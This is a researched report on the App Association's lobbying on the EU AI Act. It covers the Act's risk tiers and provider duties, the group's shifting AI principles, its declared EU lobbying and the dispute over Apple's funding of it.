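# ACT | The App Association and the EU AI Act: positions, declared lobbying and Apple's funding

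## The association, the AI Act and the EU lobby register

ACT | The App Association (officially the Association for Competitive Technology) is a trade group that lobbies governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom on behalf of small and medium-sized technology companies. Members pay no fee; corporate sponsors cover the costs, and Apple provides more than half of the money. The group's Brussels staff work on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence, among other laws.

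### Origins, offices and leaders

The group dates its beginning to 1998. According to ACT's *building for tomorrow today* (2026), a number of small technology businesses came together to oppose some of the remedies proposed in the American and European antitrust suits against Microsoft, because those remedies threatened the software their products were built on. The association later intervened on Microsoft's side when the company challenged the European Commission's 2004 decision in court.

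ACT began calling itself "the App Association" in 2008, as smartphones were changing the software market. In May 2026 it started to drop that label, which it describes as unofficial, and return to its older name. The papers it wrote while the EU was negotiating the AI Act therefore appeared under the App Association name.

The group works from Washington and Brussels. Morgan Reed was still its president in early 2026, according to an ACT report on a conference panel. He had been on the staff since 1999, according to SourceWatch's *Association for Competitive Technology*, an entry in a wiki about lobbying. Sources differ on who founded the group. Mike Sax, a software entrepreneur, is listed as "Founder and Chairperson" in the speaker biographies for ITU's *Competition Policy, Platform Ecosystems, and Fair Opportunities for Small Developers* (2026), a session that the group held at the UN's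 telecommunications agency. SourceWatch lists Jonathan Zuck as founder, and as president from 1999. In Brussels, Maria Goikoetxea, the Senior EU Policy Manager, covers the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets duties for the largest platforms, including Apple's App Store.

### Members and sponsors

ACT's membership figures come from the group itself. Its *Policy Recommendations and Priorities for the European Union 2019-2024* claimed "more than 5,000" member companies in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, and Reed testified to a US Senate subcommittee that it had "about 5,000". Outsiders cannot check these figures because ACT does not publish a list of members. ACT says on its question-and-answer page that it names companies only with their consent, to protect them from unwanted attention or attacks by opponents of its policies.

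In February 2026, 22 founders and startup leaders from 19 member companies travelled to Brussels to meet the Commission, the Council and members of Parliament, according to ACT's *Annual Global App Economy Conference Shares Top SME Tech Policy Priorities* (2026). More than 100 companies from 36 countries signed the group's letter of priorities for that year. These numbers give an idea of how many firms take an active part, but they can't confirm or refute the figure of 5,000 members, since a trade association can have thousands of members who never sign anything.

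Members of the App Association must be small, but its size test is looser than the EU's. The EU defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and with turnover or a balance sheet below set limits. The App Association uses the American small-business threshold for the industry or the OECD's limit of 250 employees, whichever is greater. It gives the example of a programming firm with $35 million in yearly revenue, which is above the American threshold of $34 million but still qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees. A company with few staff and very high revenue could therefore belong to the App Association without being an SME under EU law.

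Larger companies cannot join ACT, but they can sponsor it. Its "Who We Are" page has named Amazon, Apple, Continental, Intel, Verisign and Verizon as sponsors whose support makes free membership possible. ACT says that members "help to inform" its policy priorities, that it shares those priorities with sponsors, and that it keeps communication open with both. It acknowledges that neither members nor sponsors always agree among themselves, but it describes no procedure for settling a conflict between members and sponsors. Critics call ACT a front group, meaning a body that claims to speak for one interest while another pays for it. This practice is also called astroturfing.

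### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use, with heavier duties where the possible harm is greater. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

The top category covers nine uses that the law bans outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026.

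An AI system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It is also high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment, which is a check that a system meets the requirements before anyone sells or uses it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. Under the Omnibus, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

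Below that level, the Act mostly requires transparency. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. All other AI systems, which the Commission says are the majority, carry minimal or no risk and few or no duties.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models do not fit this scheme, because a model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts has no single use to classify. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter, whose duties depend on a model's capabilities. The chapter has applied since August 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with it.

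The Act also distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system in their work. Most of the duties fall on providers.

### An example: a health app built on another company's model

If a firm of ten people builds a health app on a large language model rented from a much bigger company, the firm is the provider of the app under the AI Act, even though it did not train the model. The bigger company is the provider of the model. A clinic that uses the app with patients is a deployer, and someone who uses it privately at home has no duties under the Act.

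What the small firm has to do depends on what it says the app is for:

- **Advice on sleep or diet, in a chat window.** The firm must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It must also see to it that generated text or images carry a machine-readable mark.
- **Diagnosis or advice on treatment.** The app is now probably a medical device. If device law requires an outside body to check it, as it does for most software of this kind, the app is also a high-risk AI system, and the firm takes on the whole list of duties from risk management to conformity assessment.
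- **Setting the price of someone's health insurance.** This use is on the Annex III list, so the app is high-risk even though it is not a medical device.
- **Reading employees' moods from their faces or voices, for their employer.** The Act bans this, except for medical or safety reasons.

The same ten people using the same rented model can therefore face anything from a requirement to show a line of text on the screen to a prohibition. Customers can also change which obligations apply. A clinic that began using the sleep adviser to decide which emergency patients to see first would take on the duties of a provider. A company would also take on those duties if it put its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modified one, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

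The bigger company has its own duties, whatever the app does. Under Article 53 it must keep technical documentation on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the model is among the most capable, Article 55 also requires the company to test it for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

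A small firm that builds a diagnostic app on a bigger company's model can hardly document the app's accuracy without knowing how the model behaves, and Article 53 of the AI Act lets the model's provider withhold trade secrets. App developers therefore have a reason to want the law to put more of the work on the companies that make the models. The interests of the App Association's members and sponsors can differ on this question, because two of its sponsors, Amazon and Apple, make such models themselves and would have more work to do.

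The Act makes some allowances for size. SMEs can file simpler technical documentation and pay lower fees for conformity assessment. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI systems under a regulator's supervision and guidance. These allowances do not exempt small providers from the high-risk requirements.

### How the law came about, and where lobby groups could take part

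The European Commission drafts EU laws such as the AI Act. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the Parliament then each settle on a version, and negotiators from all three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

| Date | Step | Openings for a lobby group |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | Written comments through the Commission's website until August 2021; meetings with Commission officials |
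| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | Papers for, and meetings with, national ministries and their missions in Brussels |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position | Meetings with members and their staff; draft amendments; committee events |
| June to December 2023 | Trilogues, ending in a deal in December | No public consultation; letters to negotiators and private meetings |
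| March to May 2024 | The Parliament and the Council formally approve the text | Little left to change |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Consultations on guidelines, technical standards and the Code of Practice |

These openings differ in how much the public can see. The Commission publishes the comments it receives on a proposal online under the sender's name, so anyone can look up what a group asked for in the summer of 2021. A paper that a lobbyist emails to a ministry or hands to a member of Parliament becomes public only if one side releases it or someone obtains it through a request for documents.

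The gap matters more than usual for this law because the text changed a good deal after the public comment period. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short timeline by its research service, shows that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on GPAI models. A group that commented on the 2021 proposal had therefore seen a draft without that chapter. Its position on the GPAI rules would be in papers from the later stages, when no institution was systematically collecting and publishing them.

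### The Transparency Register and the record of meetings

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws. No law requires groups to register, but commissioners and their senior officials meet only registered lobbyists, and the Parliament gives long-term passes only to people from registered organisations. The App Association has been on the register since July 2010. Its submissions to the Commission, such as its feedback on the planned Digital Fairness Act (ACT, 2025), include its register number, so readers can easily match them to its entry.

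The website LobbyFacts republishes the entries and keeps older versions, so that readers can follow an organisation over time. An entry covers the following:

- **Costs.** The organisation estimates what it spent on EU lobbying in a financial year and picks a band. The App Association's band for 2023, for instance, was €100,000 to €199,999, so the real sum could be almost double the lower figure.
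- **Staff.** It states how many people lobby and how much of their time this takes. Two people who spend half their time on it count as one full-time post. The entry also names those who hold a pass to the Parliament.
- **Consultancies and clients.** An organisation that hires a lobbying firm names the firm and gives a band for the fee. The lobbying firm, in its own entry, lists its clients, and a reader can compare the two.
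- **Contributions and affiliations.** There are fields for major financial contributions and for the networks and associations to which the organisation belongs.
- **Interests.** The organisation lists the policy areas and EU files it follows.

The organisation declared all of this itself. The cost figure covers all its EU lobbying, so it can't be used to work out how much was spent on the AI Act rather than on, say, the DMA. According to Soler's Euronews article *Big tech, banking, energy*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that study lobbying, want a legally binding register, which they say is the only way to impose meaningful sanctions for inaccurate data.

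The Commission publishes a separate record of lobby meetings. Since November 2014 it has disclosed those held by commissioners, their cabinets (personal staffs of advisers) and directors-general, the civil servants who head its departments. Each notice gives the date, the people who attended and a subject, which may be as vague as "Digital policies". The Commission did not routinely publish meetings with more junior staff, including the heads of unit and policy officers who do much of the drafting. These are the people a lobbyist might most want to talk to about the wording of a particular article. The lack of listed meetings on the AI Act is therefore weak evidence that none took place. In the Parliament, the members who steered a bill through committee had to publish their meetings with lobbyists about it throughout the negotiations, but other members came under a similar duty only in late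 2023.

In January 2025 the Commission extended its disclosure of meetings with lobbyists from about 400 top officials to around 1,500 and began to publish minutes, according to Soler. The AI Act had then been in force for five months.

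## What the association asked for during the negotiations, 2021 to mid-2024

The App Association published little about the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. Its only known discussion of the draft law at any length from those years is a blog post from October 2023. Its other writing on AI was mostly general advice for governments, often with the United States in mind. Working out what it asked of the EU requires combining these documents with a survey reply from 2020 and a post on the finished law.

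### The documents and their dates

The App Association's *EU Policy Guide*, an undated brochure for members that predates the Act, mentions AI recommendations that the group gave EU policymakers in 2019. In the brochure, the group made broad requests: public money for research, one approach for the whole EU, and no overregulation that would slow development.

The App Association became more specific in 2020, when the Commission asked for views on its White Paper on AI, the policy document that led up to the Act. In its *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), submitted on 9 June, the association questioned how the Commission would decide which uses of AI were high-risk.

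The comment period on the proposal itself closed on 6 August 2021, according to *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Searches found no comment from the App Association in that round. It may not have sent one, and the lack of a comment doesn't indicate what it thought of the original draft.

The first sign of the App Association's views after the AI Act proposal is *Comments of ACT* (2021), a letter it sent on 19 August 2021 to NIST, the US standards agency, about a planned framework for managing AI risks. The association attached a copy of its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

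Nothing comparable about the EU law has surfaced from the next two years, when the Council and the Parliament rewrote the text. The App Association published *Pioneering AI Policy* (2023), its post about the draft, on 17 October 2023, four months into the trilogues. The group revised its principles in November and presented the new version on its blog on the 30th, eight days before the negotiators reached a deal. It sent an open letter to "Global Policymakers" around the start of 2024. Its framework on the roles of different companies dates from May 2024, when the Council gave its final approval, so it came too late to affect the text. The post on the finished Act is undated, but in it the group refers to the law's "recent finalisation".

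### How the AI principles changed between 2021 and 2023

The 2021 principles were ten recommendations for any government, and several resemble duties now in the AI Act. The App Association supported making algorithms, datasets and decisions auditable. It wanted developers to report adverse events promptly to oversight bodies. It also wanted governments to require truthful, understandable statements about a system's purpose and risks, and to require companies to identify, disclose and reduce bias.

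The App Association's *Policy Principles for AI*, the November 2023 revision, dropped the points about audits and adverse events. It changed "requiring" truthful statements to "encouraging" them, and only for systems intended for consumers. In place of the requirement on bias, the group recommended regulatory scrutiny of datasets and best practices for everyone from developers to consumers. It added a principle that compliance measures should not undercut intellectual property or trade secrets. On transparency, it now wanted research into the costs and benefits of legal mandates and when they would help.

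The group said it made the update because of new privacy laws and the arrival of tools such as ChatGPT, but it gave no reason for dropping audits and incident reports. The same softer wording appears in an undated edition, the App Association's *Policy Recommendations for AI*, so the change was probably deliberate.

Both later editions refer to Congress and the US Federal Trade Commission, and neither mentions the AI Act. They show how the group's thinking was changing during the trilogues, but they are poor evidence of what it told negotiators in Brussels. Not all of its members shared its wariness about new rules. In the post of 30 November, the App Association warned that heavy rules would be out of date within five to ten years "at best", but also quoted a project manager at a member company, LucidCircus, who thought that some compliance process for AI "will eventually be needed".

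### Support and lighter duties for small firms

The App Association's most consistent request was for relief for SMEs, arguing that added costs and complexity disrupt small businesses the most. A ten-person firm that has to write technical documentation for a high-risk system can't spread the work over thousands of staff or the cost over millions of customers.

The association had applied this reasoning even to voluntary measures in 2020, when the Commission was considering a voluntary label for AI systems outside the high-risk category. It called any such label premature, arguing that the technology would outpace it and that, on top of existing law, it would create an unfair difference between companies that could afford to take part and those that could not. It wrote that small firms needed the EU's planned innovation hubs to provide practical information on EU funding and guides to complying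 with regulation.

By October 2023 the draft contained the allowances for SMEs on sandboxes, documentation and assessment fees, and the App Association said it was "thrilled" with the recognition. It still hoped for "further SME accommodations" but named none. In support, it argued that compliance could raise an SME's spending on AI by up to 17 per cent.

The group gave no source for the 17 per cent. In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE, a larger federation, cited a figure of well over €300,000, taken from a study for the Commission, for a 50-person firm that puts one AI-enabled product on the market. Either cost would hurt a small company. But the heavy costs come with high-risk systems, and the App Association said in the same October post that most AI systems would carry minimal risk.

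SME groups without the App Association's sponsors also complained about costs. Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs in standard-setting, told the Commission in its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* that the proposal risked hampering innovation and overburdening SMEs.

The App Association went further in May 2024, when its *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* recommended that governments base any requirements for small AI developers and users on "demonstrated harms". The AI Act instead lists risky uses and sets duties for them before anything has gone wrong. Taken literally, the recommendation would let a small company sell a new system for scoring exams without special duties until someone had shown that such systems do harm.

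### A narrow and clear high-risk category

The App Association wanted the law to judge AI by how people use it. In its 2020 reply, it argued that risk comes more from how decision-makers use a system's output, and in what context, than from the application itself. It complained that it was unclear who would decide what was high-risk, or how, and that the test "lacks nuance". In October 2023, it wrote that if the draft labelled basic AI models high-risk regardless of their use, lawmakers might overlook the models' benefits. It conceded that too general an approach could make particular applications less safe for consumers.

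In its open letter, the App Association asked governments to scale requirements to risk. It cited outright bans on certain uses as an example of the "one-size-fits-all" policy it opposed. The adopted Act nevertheless banned eight practices.

The Commission's draft already classified most systems by use, through the Annex III list. In the autumn of 2023, the argument was over exceptions to that list. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, which 118 organisations signed, describes two versions. The Council wanted to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament wanted to count a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer who thought its system posed no such risk would notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

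The signatories, among them the consumer federation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory, blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change. They objected mainly that a company would decide for itself whether the law's heaviest duties applied to it. They expected legal uncertainty, different interpretations in different countries, authorities without the staff to check developers' claims, and an advantage for unscrupulous developers over responsible ones. They asked for the Commission's original wording to be restored.

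No known App Association paper supports or opposes these exceptions. The association said it wanted the category to be both narrow and clear, and the exceptions make it narrower but less clear. A developer could apply the original list by looking up the product's purpose, but the exceptions require a judgement that a small firm without lawyers may find hard to make.

The negotiators kept a form of the exemptions in Article 6(3). According to the Commission questionnaire that the App Association later answered in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems*, they cover systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk because they meet one of that paragraph's conditions. One condition is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts job applications into a standard format could be exempt, but a tool that ranks the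 applicants could not, because systems that profile people are never exempt. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required providers relying on an exemption to document their assessment and register the system.

### Limits on duties for general-purpose AI

There is less evidence for this demand than for the other two, and it dates from later. The Commission's original text largely exempted the developers of general-purpose models, as a group of AI researchers complained in the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The App Association's October 2023 post mentions the new definitions of "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" and contains the warning about labelling basic models high-risk, but it makes no specific request about what the companies that develop such models should have to do.

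Once the text was final, the App Association wrote in a post on the Act that it was "concerned about the broad scope of GPAI" and about the cost of compliance for SMEs and startups. It took up the subject again in May 2025, in its *Comments of ACT* (2025) to the EU's AI Office.

Other trade associations campaigned openly on this question during the negotiations, but there is no sign that the App Association joined their public statements:

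- On 27 September 2022 ten associations urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. The announcement by BSA (2022), the software industry group that led the effort, does not name the other nine, so it can't settle whether the App Association was one of them.
- On 29 September 2023 fifteen associations signed BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). The App Association was not among them.
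- On 23 November 2023 DIGITALEUROPE and 32 other industry bodies, nearly all of them national associations, signed the statement that contains the €300,000 figure. The App Association's name is missing there too.
- On 27 November 2023 six groups signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). One of them was the Developers Alliance, which is a different organisation from the App Association.

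The App Association did sign joint letters on other EU laws. One was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi Association Letter on IRA and EU Issues* (2023), whose signatories wanted pressure on the EU over the DMA, the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and a certification scheme for cloud services.

The call of 29 September 2023 broadly reflects what the wider industry wanted. Its signatories asked lawmakers to focus on general-purpose systems only when someone uses them for high-risk purposes, and to limit Annex III to "truly high-risk" cases. They also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do. They asked the EU not to duplicate existing law, including copyright law.

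In its later post on the finished Act, however, the App Association welcomed the copyright rules meant to tell creators when companies train AI on their work, because its members earn their living from copyrighted software. But it asked for more guidance on how those rules would work.

### Who in the value chain should carry a duty

Several companies are usually involved in an AI product. Throughout its papers from 2021 to 2024, the App Association argued that those best able to reduce a risk, given their knowledge and position, should have "appropriate incentives" to do so. Its *Response to the OECD consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024) called this "the shared responsibility concept".

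The App Association wrote of "appropriate responsibilities and incentives" only in its May 2024 framework. An incentive is weaker than a legal duty. A company may have an incentive to test its model because customers would otherwise leave, even if no law requires it to. Under the framework, the developer of a foundation model, meaning a large model that others adapt, should look for bias and safety problems, document what it did about them, and explain how to use the model and what its limits are. The developer of a finished product should specify what the product is for, design it so that people can act on its output safely, and give clear instructions to the organisations that use it. Those organisations should then set rules for their staff and make sure that a person can override the machine.

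For example, the ten-person firm with a diagnostic app knows what the app is for and what doctors see on the screen, so it should be the one to state the app's purpose and give doctors a way to reject its suggestions. But the firm can't see the data behind the underlying model. If the model performs worse for women than for men, the model's provider is much better placed to find the cause and fix it. The provider can also do this once for all its customers, whereas hundreds of small firms would each have to test the same model from outside.

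The principle therefore supports fewer duties for small developers and more for large model providers. Some of the provider's duties would apply whatever its customers did with the model, because a flaw in the training can reappear in every product built on it. This is in tension with the App Association's other argument, that risk depends on use. A rule based purely on use puts most of the burden on the company that chooses the use, often the small app developer.

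The two ideas are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls, and the framework is an attempt to divide responsibility this way. But the App Association never specified which of the tasks should be legal obligations, or who should bear the risk when a small developer is excused because no one has yet demonstrated harm. Its members and its sponsors may disagree on both questions.

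The framework kept some of the 2021 principles in a milder form. Under it, developers should use algorithms that are auditable "when feasible", and users should report errors and harms to the developer. In 2021 the group had wanted such reports to go to an oversight body.

### A different position from another SME group

The App Association left open what large providers should have to do, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says its network includes 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, took a position. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, written while members of the Parliament were still weighing their options, argued that model providers should carry a fair share of the burden and make their systems conform to EU requirements as far as possible before selling them.

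The association said that most SMEs reach large models through an interface that a handful of companies control. It argued that if the Act put the duties for such systems on downstream firms, those firms would have to vouch for training data they had never seen, the accuracy of a model they had not built, and another company's risk and quality management. This would be expensive at best and impossible at worst, and small firms would depend entirely on their supplier's good faith. More than 50 small and medium-sized innovators signed an open letter that included the demand.

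The Alliance also accused Big Tech of using shell organisations to pose as representatives of startups and SMEs, but it did not name any of the organisations in that text.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* (2023), published after the December 2023 deal, welcomed the regulation of very large models, under criteria that leave SMEs out, as a help to small firms further down the supply chain. The App Association's worry about the "broad scope" of the general-purpose AI rules was partly about a different set of duties. It objected to the minimum duties for all general-purpose models, which can apply to a small company that trains its own. A firm that only rents a model does not take on those duties, though its supplier might pass on the cost.

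The two groups may have different kinds of members, so their disagreement does not prove that either misrepresents its own. But the App Association's position can't be taken as the view of European SMEs in general. The Alliance's proposal offered more concrete relief to firms that build on someone else's model, and the App Association's own principle about knowledge and ability supports that proposal. No known paper shows the App Association making that case while the text could still be changed.

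### The demands and the adopted text

The table compares four parts of the AI Act with what the App Association wrote before and after the deal. The summary of one part, the GPAI duties, comes from *Political agreement on the AI Act* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

| Subject | App Association before the deal | Adopted text | App Association on the finished Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Welcomed free priority access for SMEs | Priority access for SMEs, generally free | "A step in the right direction", if implemented effectively |
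| Assessment fees | Welcomed fees that reflect SMEs' finances; said overall costs remained high | Lower fees in proportion to a firm's size | Same verdict as on sandboxes |
| Article 6 exemptions | Wanted a clear category tied to use; no known position on the exemptions | Listed systems are exempt if they meet set conditions and pose no significant risk | No comment on the exemptions; categories must be clear and not serve "regulatory overreach" |
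| GPAI duties | Warned against labelling basic models high-risk; no known request on providers' duties | Documentation, copyright compliance and a training-data summary for all; risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports for the most powerful models | Concerned about the scope and the cost for SMEs |

The App Association also thought the finished Act left organisations using high-risk systems uncertain about what they had to disclose, and that disclosures about models trained in-house could reveal proprietary information. It found the Act's overlaps with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and other digital rules confusing for small firms. It supported the goal of one set of rules for the whole EU, as it had before the proposal.

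A match between the App Association's demands and the law does not show that the group influenced the law. Priority access to sandboxes and lower fees for small providers were already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, and the association had not mentioned either in its written answers the year before. The Article 6 exemptions had other backers, including CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies. CCIA Europe listed the chance for developers to show that a system is not high-risk among the few parts of the December 2023 deal that it welcomed.

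## Declared spending, meetings and the dispute over Apple's funding

The App Association's own entry in the Transparency Register is the main public source on its lobbying in Brussels. The facts about Apple's funding of the group came out separately, after journalists and campaigners pressed the group for them.

### What the group declared for 2023

The App Association declared that it spent between €100,000 and €199,999 on EU lobbying in 2023, the year of the trilogues. According to LobbyFacts' copy of the entry for 20 April 2024, four people did the work. One spent half their working time on it, two spent a quarter and one spent a tenth, equal to 1.1 full-time posts. The group also paid a consultancy, Lighthouse Europe, between €50,000 and €99,999. If the declared total includes this fee, the fee made up at least a quarter of it and perhaps nearly all.

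The App Association's lobbying operation is small by Brussels standards. Digital companies and their associations declared €113 million in lobbying spending for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which reports on a study of the register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The App Association's spending was less than 0.2 per cent of the 2023 figure.

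Two people from the group, including Mike Sax, held passes to the Parliament in April 2024. Both passes were issued in October 2023, and a colleague's earlier pass had expired in March 2023. The group therefore seems to have had no pass holder in June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. Its staff could still have visited as guests of an MEP.

The entry lists twelve interests, ranging from online piracy to taxation, with artificial intelligence first. Neither the AI Act nor the DMA is named there. The group lobbied openly on the DMA, so the AI Act's absence is only weak evidence that the group did not lobby on it.

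The group declared no major contributions or member organisations. It declared five affiliations, including the International Chamber of Commerce and two constituencies of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

Some critics think the declared spending is too low. In *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank, who work for SOMO (a Dutch research organisation), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, point out that the group's Belgian accounts show total expenditure of €378,000 in 2022. The comparison is a fair reason to question the declaration, but it doesn't settle whether the declared figure is too low. Total expenditure would include rent, administration and events for members, and the accounts cover a different year from the declaration. But the accounts may leave out work on EU laws by staff on the Washington office's payroll.

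Older declarations remain available on the EU's open data portal, according to the EU Transparency Register's guidelines. But the published accounts of the group's lobbying quote only one spending band, so they don't show whether its spending rose while the AI Act was being passed. The clearest change in the entry since April 2024 is in the members field, which was empty then and held 488 names by late 2025.

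### Nine meetings at the Commission

The Commission disclosed nine meetings between its top level and the App Association from November 2014 to April 2024. Cabinet advisers represented the Commission at all nine.

| Date | Cabinet | Subject in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2015 | Günther Oettinger | Intellectual property task force |
| 10 November 2017 | Elżbieta Bieńkowska | Standard-essential patents |
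| 26 October 2018 | Andrus Ansip | Standard-essential patents |
| 17 February 2020 | Margrethe Vestager | Platform policy |
| 12 June 2020 | Thierry Breton | Digital Services Act |
| 6 October 2020 | Margrethe Vestager | Digital Markets Act |
| 21 April 2022 | Valdis Dombrovskis | WTO matters |
| 8 September 2022 | Margrethe Vestager | "Digital policies" |
| 8 September 2022 | Margrethe Vestager | Rules for mobile phones, cordless phones and tablets |

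Early concerns included standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use to make a product that follows a technical standard such as 5G. In 2020 the focus shifted to platforms, as the Commission prepared the DMA and the Digital Services Act. The meeting with Breton's adviser took place three days after the App Association submitted its reply on the AI White Paper, but the notice mentions only the Digital Services Act.

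Three of the meetings came after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but none of their notices mentions AI. The meeting on "Digital policies" is the most likely to have touched on AI, because Vestager had presented the proposal with Breton and the Council was still working on its position in September 2022. But the phrase could equally refer to the DMA or to several laws.

The list leaves out meetings with less senior officials, which can be numerous. ACT's *Global App Economy Conference* (2025), a brochure about the group's first such event in Brussels, reports 40 meetings with policymakers: 27 in the Parliament, 10 at the Commission and 3 with national intellectual property attachés. ACT thus counted more Commission meetings around one conference than the Commission had disclosed in over nine years. The AI Act was among the topics, and according to the brochure, staff of the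 Commission's digital department asked for help in shaping a service desk for the law. The Act was already in force by then, so the 2025 figures don't show how much contact ACT had with policymakers during the negotiations.

No published record has been found of a meeting between the App Association and a member of the Parliament about the draft AI Act. This is meaningful evidence mainly about the members who steered the bill, because they had to publish such meetings throughout.

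Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report on lobbying over the AI Act, drew on internal documents. Its summary names Google, Microsoft and Meta, but not Apple or the App Association.

### How much Apple pays

On 19 September 2022 Bloomberg published an investigation into the group's funding, which also appeared on Bloomberg Law as *Apple Flexes Muscle as Quiet Power Behind App Group* (2022). Bloomberg reported that the "vast majority" of the group's money came from Apple. Four former employees, who asked not to be named, said that Apple played a dominant part behind the scenes in shaping policy positions, although it was not a member of the group.

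The App Association confirmed to Gizmodo that Apple had provided more than 50 per cent of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, but gave no dollar amount (*Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*). Bloomberg's sources said the true share was far higher than half.

Estimates put the group's sponsorship revenue for 2020 at about $9 million. Apple's share, more than half, would be more than $4.5 million, or roughly €3.9 million at that year's exchange rate. Even this minimum is about 20 times the top of the band that the group declared for EU lobbying in 2023. The comparison is limited because Apple's share is part of the group's worldwide income, while the declared figure covers only the cost of lobbying EU institutions three years later. Nobody outside the group can say what Apple's money paid for.

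The budget later grew to $13.5 million, and in 2023, after repeated pressure from LobbyControl, the group confirmed that half of it came from Apple, according to Silva and colleagues. The top of the EU lobbying band is less than 2 per cent of that budget, which suggests that the App Association worked mainly elsewhere, above all in the United States.

### Who decides what the group says

The association has admitted the funding, so the remaining dispute is about control. Its executives told Bloomberg that they consider Apple's views but do not take direction from the company, and that the two sometimes simply agree. Karen Groppe, then its senior director of global communications, told Gizmodo that "our members drive the organization's policy and legislative agenda" and had done so since 1998.

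On its question-and-answer page, ACT makes the weaker claim that members "help to inform" its priorities. As an example of their influence, it describes how they pressed the US Congress for broadband funding in the 2021 infrastructure law. The page has no European example.

A sponsor's influence is hard to detect when the sponsor and the members want the same thing. It is easier to look for in disputes over app stores, where Apple earns money from developers by taking a commission of 15 to 30 per cent. Here the critics have a good deal of evidence:

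- **The US Supreme Court, 2019.** The court allowed iPhone owners to sue Apple over the price of apps. Morgan Reed, the group's president, said it was "extremely disappointed".
- **A commercial court in Paris, 2022.** The App Association intervened on Apple's side in a case about the terms Apple set for French developers. France's economy ministry called the intervention "purely opportunistic, dilatory and unnecessary". The court fined Apple €1 million for abusive clauses.
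- **The DMA.** The group argued that alternative app stores could damage consumer trust and lead to security problems and copying. Apple took much the same line.

Some small developers may sincerely agree with Apple about this. A customer who has never heard of a two-person firm may still buy its app because they trust the store. At the 2025 conference in Brussels, the founder of one member company, vaic.at, called the DMA "problematic" and feared it could break encryption. The group chose which members to quote, so the remark shows that some members hold this view but not how common it is.

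All of this evidence concerns competition law and app stores, not the AI Act. The evidence gives reason to ask whether Apple also shaped the group's papers on AI, but no leaked document, court filing or former employee's account made public so far shows that it did.

### The complaint of July 2023

In July 2023 the two campaign groups asked the register's secretariat to remove the App Association. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* accuses the association of giving misleading information in the register, hiding its membership and misleading lawmakers about the interests it represents. If removed, the association would have lost its long-term passes to the Parliament and its meetings with senior Commission officials. The evidence in the announcement was again about the DMA and the antitrust cases.

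The complaint about funding may have been weak under the existing rules. In the same announcement, Verena Leyendecker of LobbyControl objected that groups like this could deal with the EU institutions "without having to disclose their funding", and called for trade associations to be required to disclose it. If they were not already required to, leaving the contributions field empty did not break the rules.

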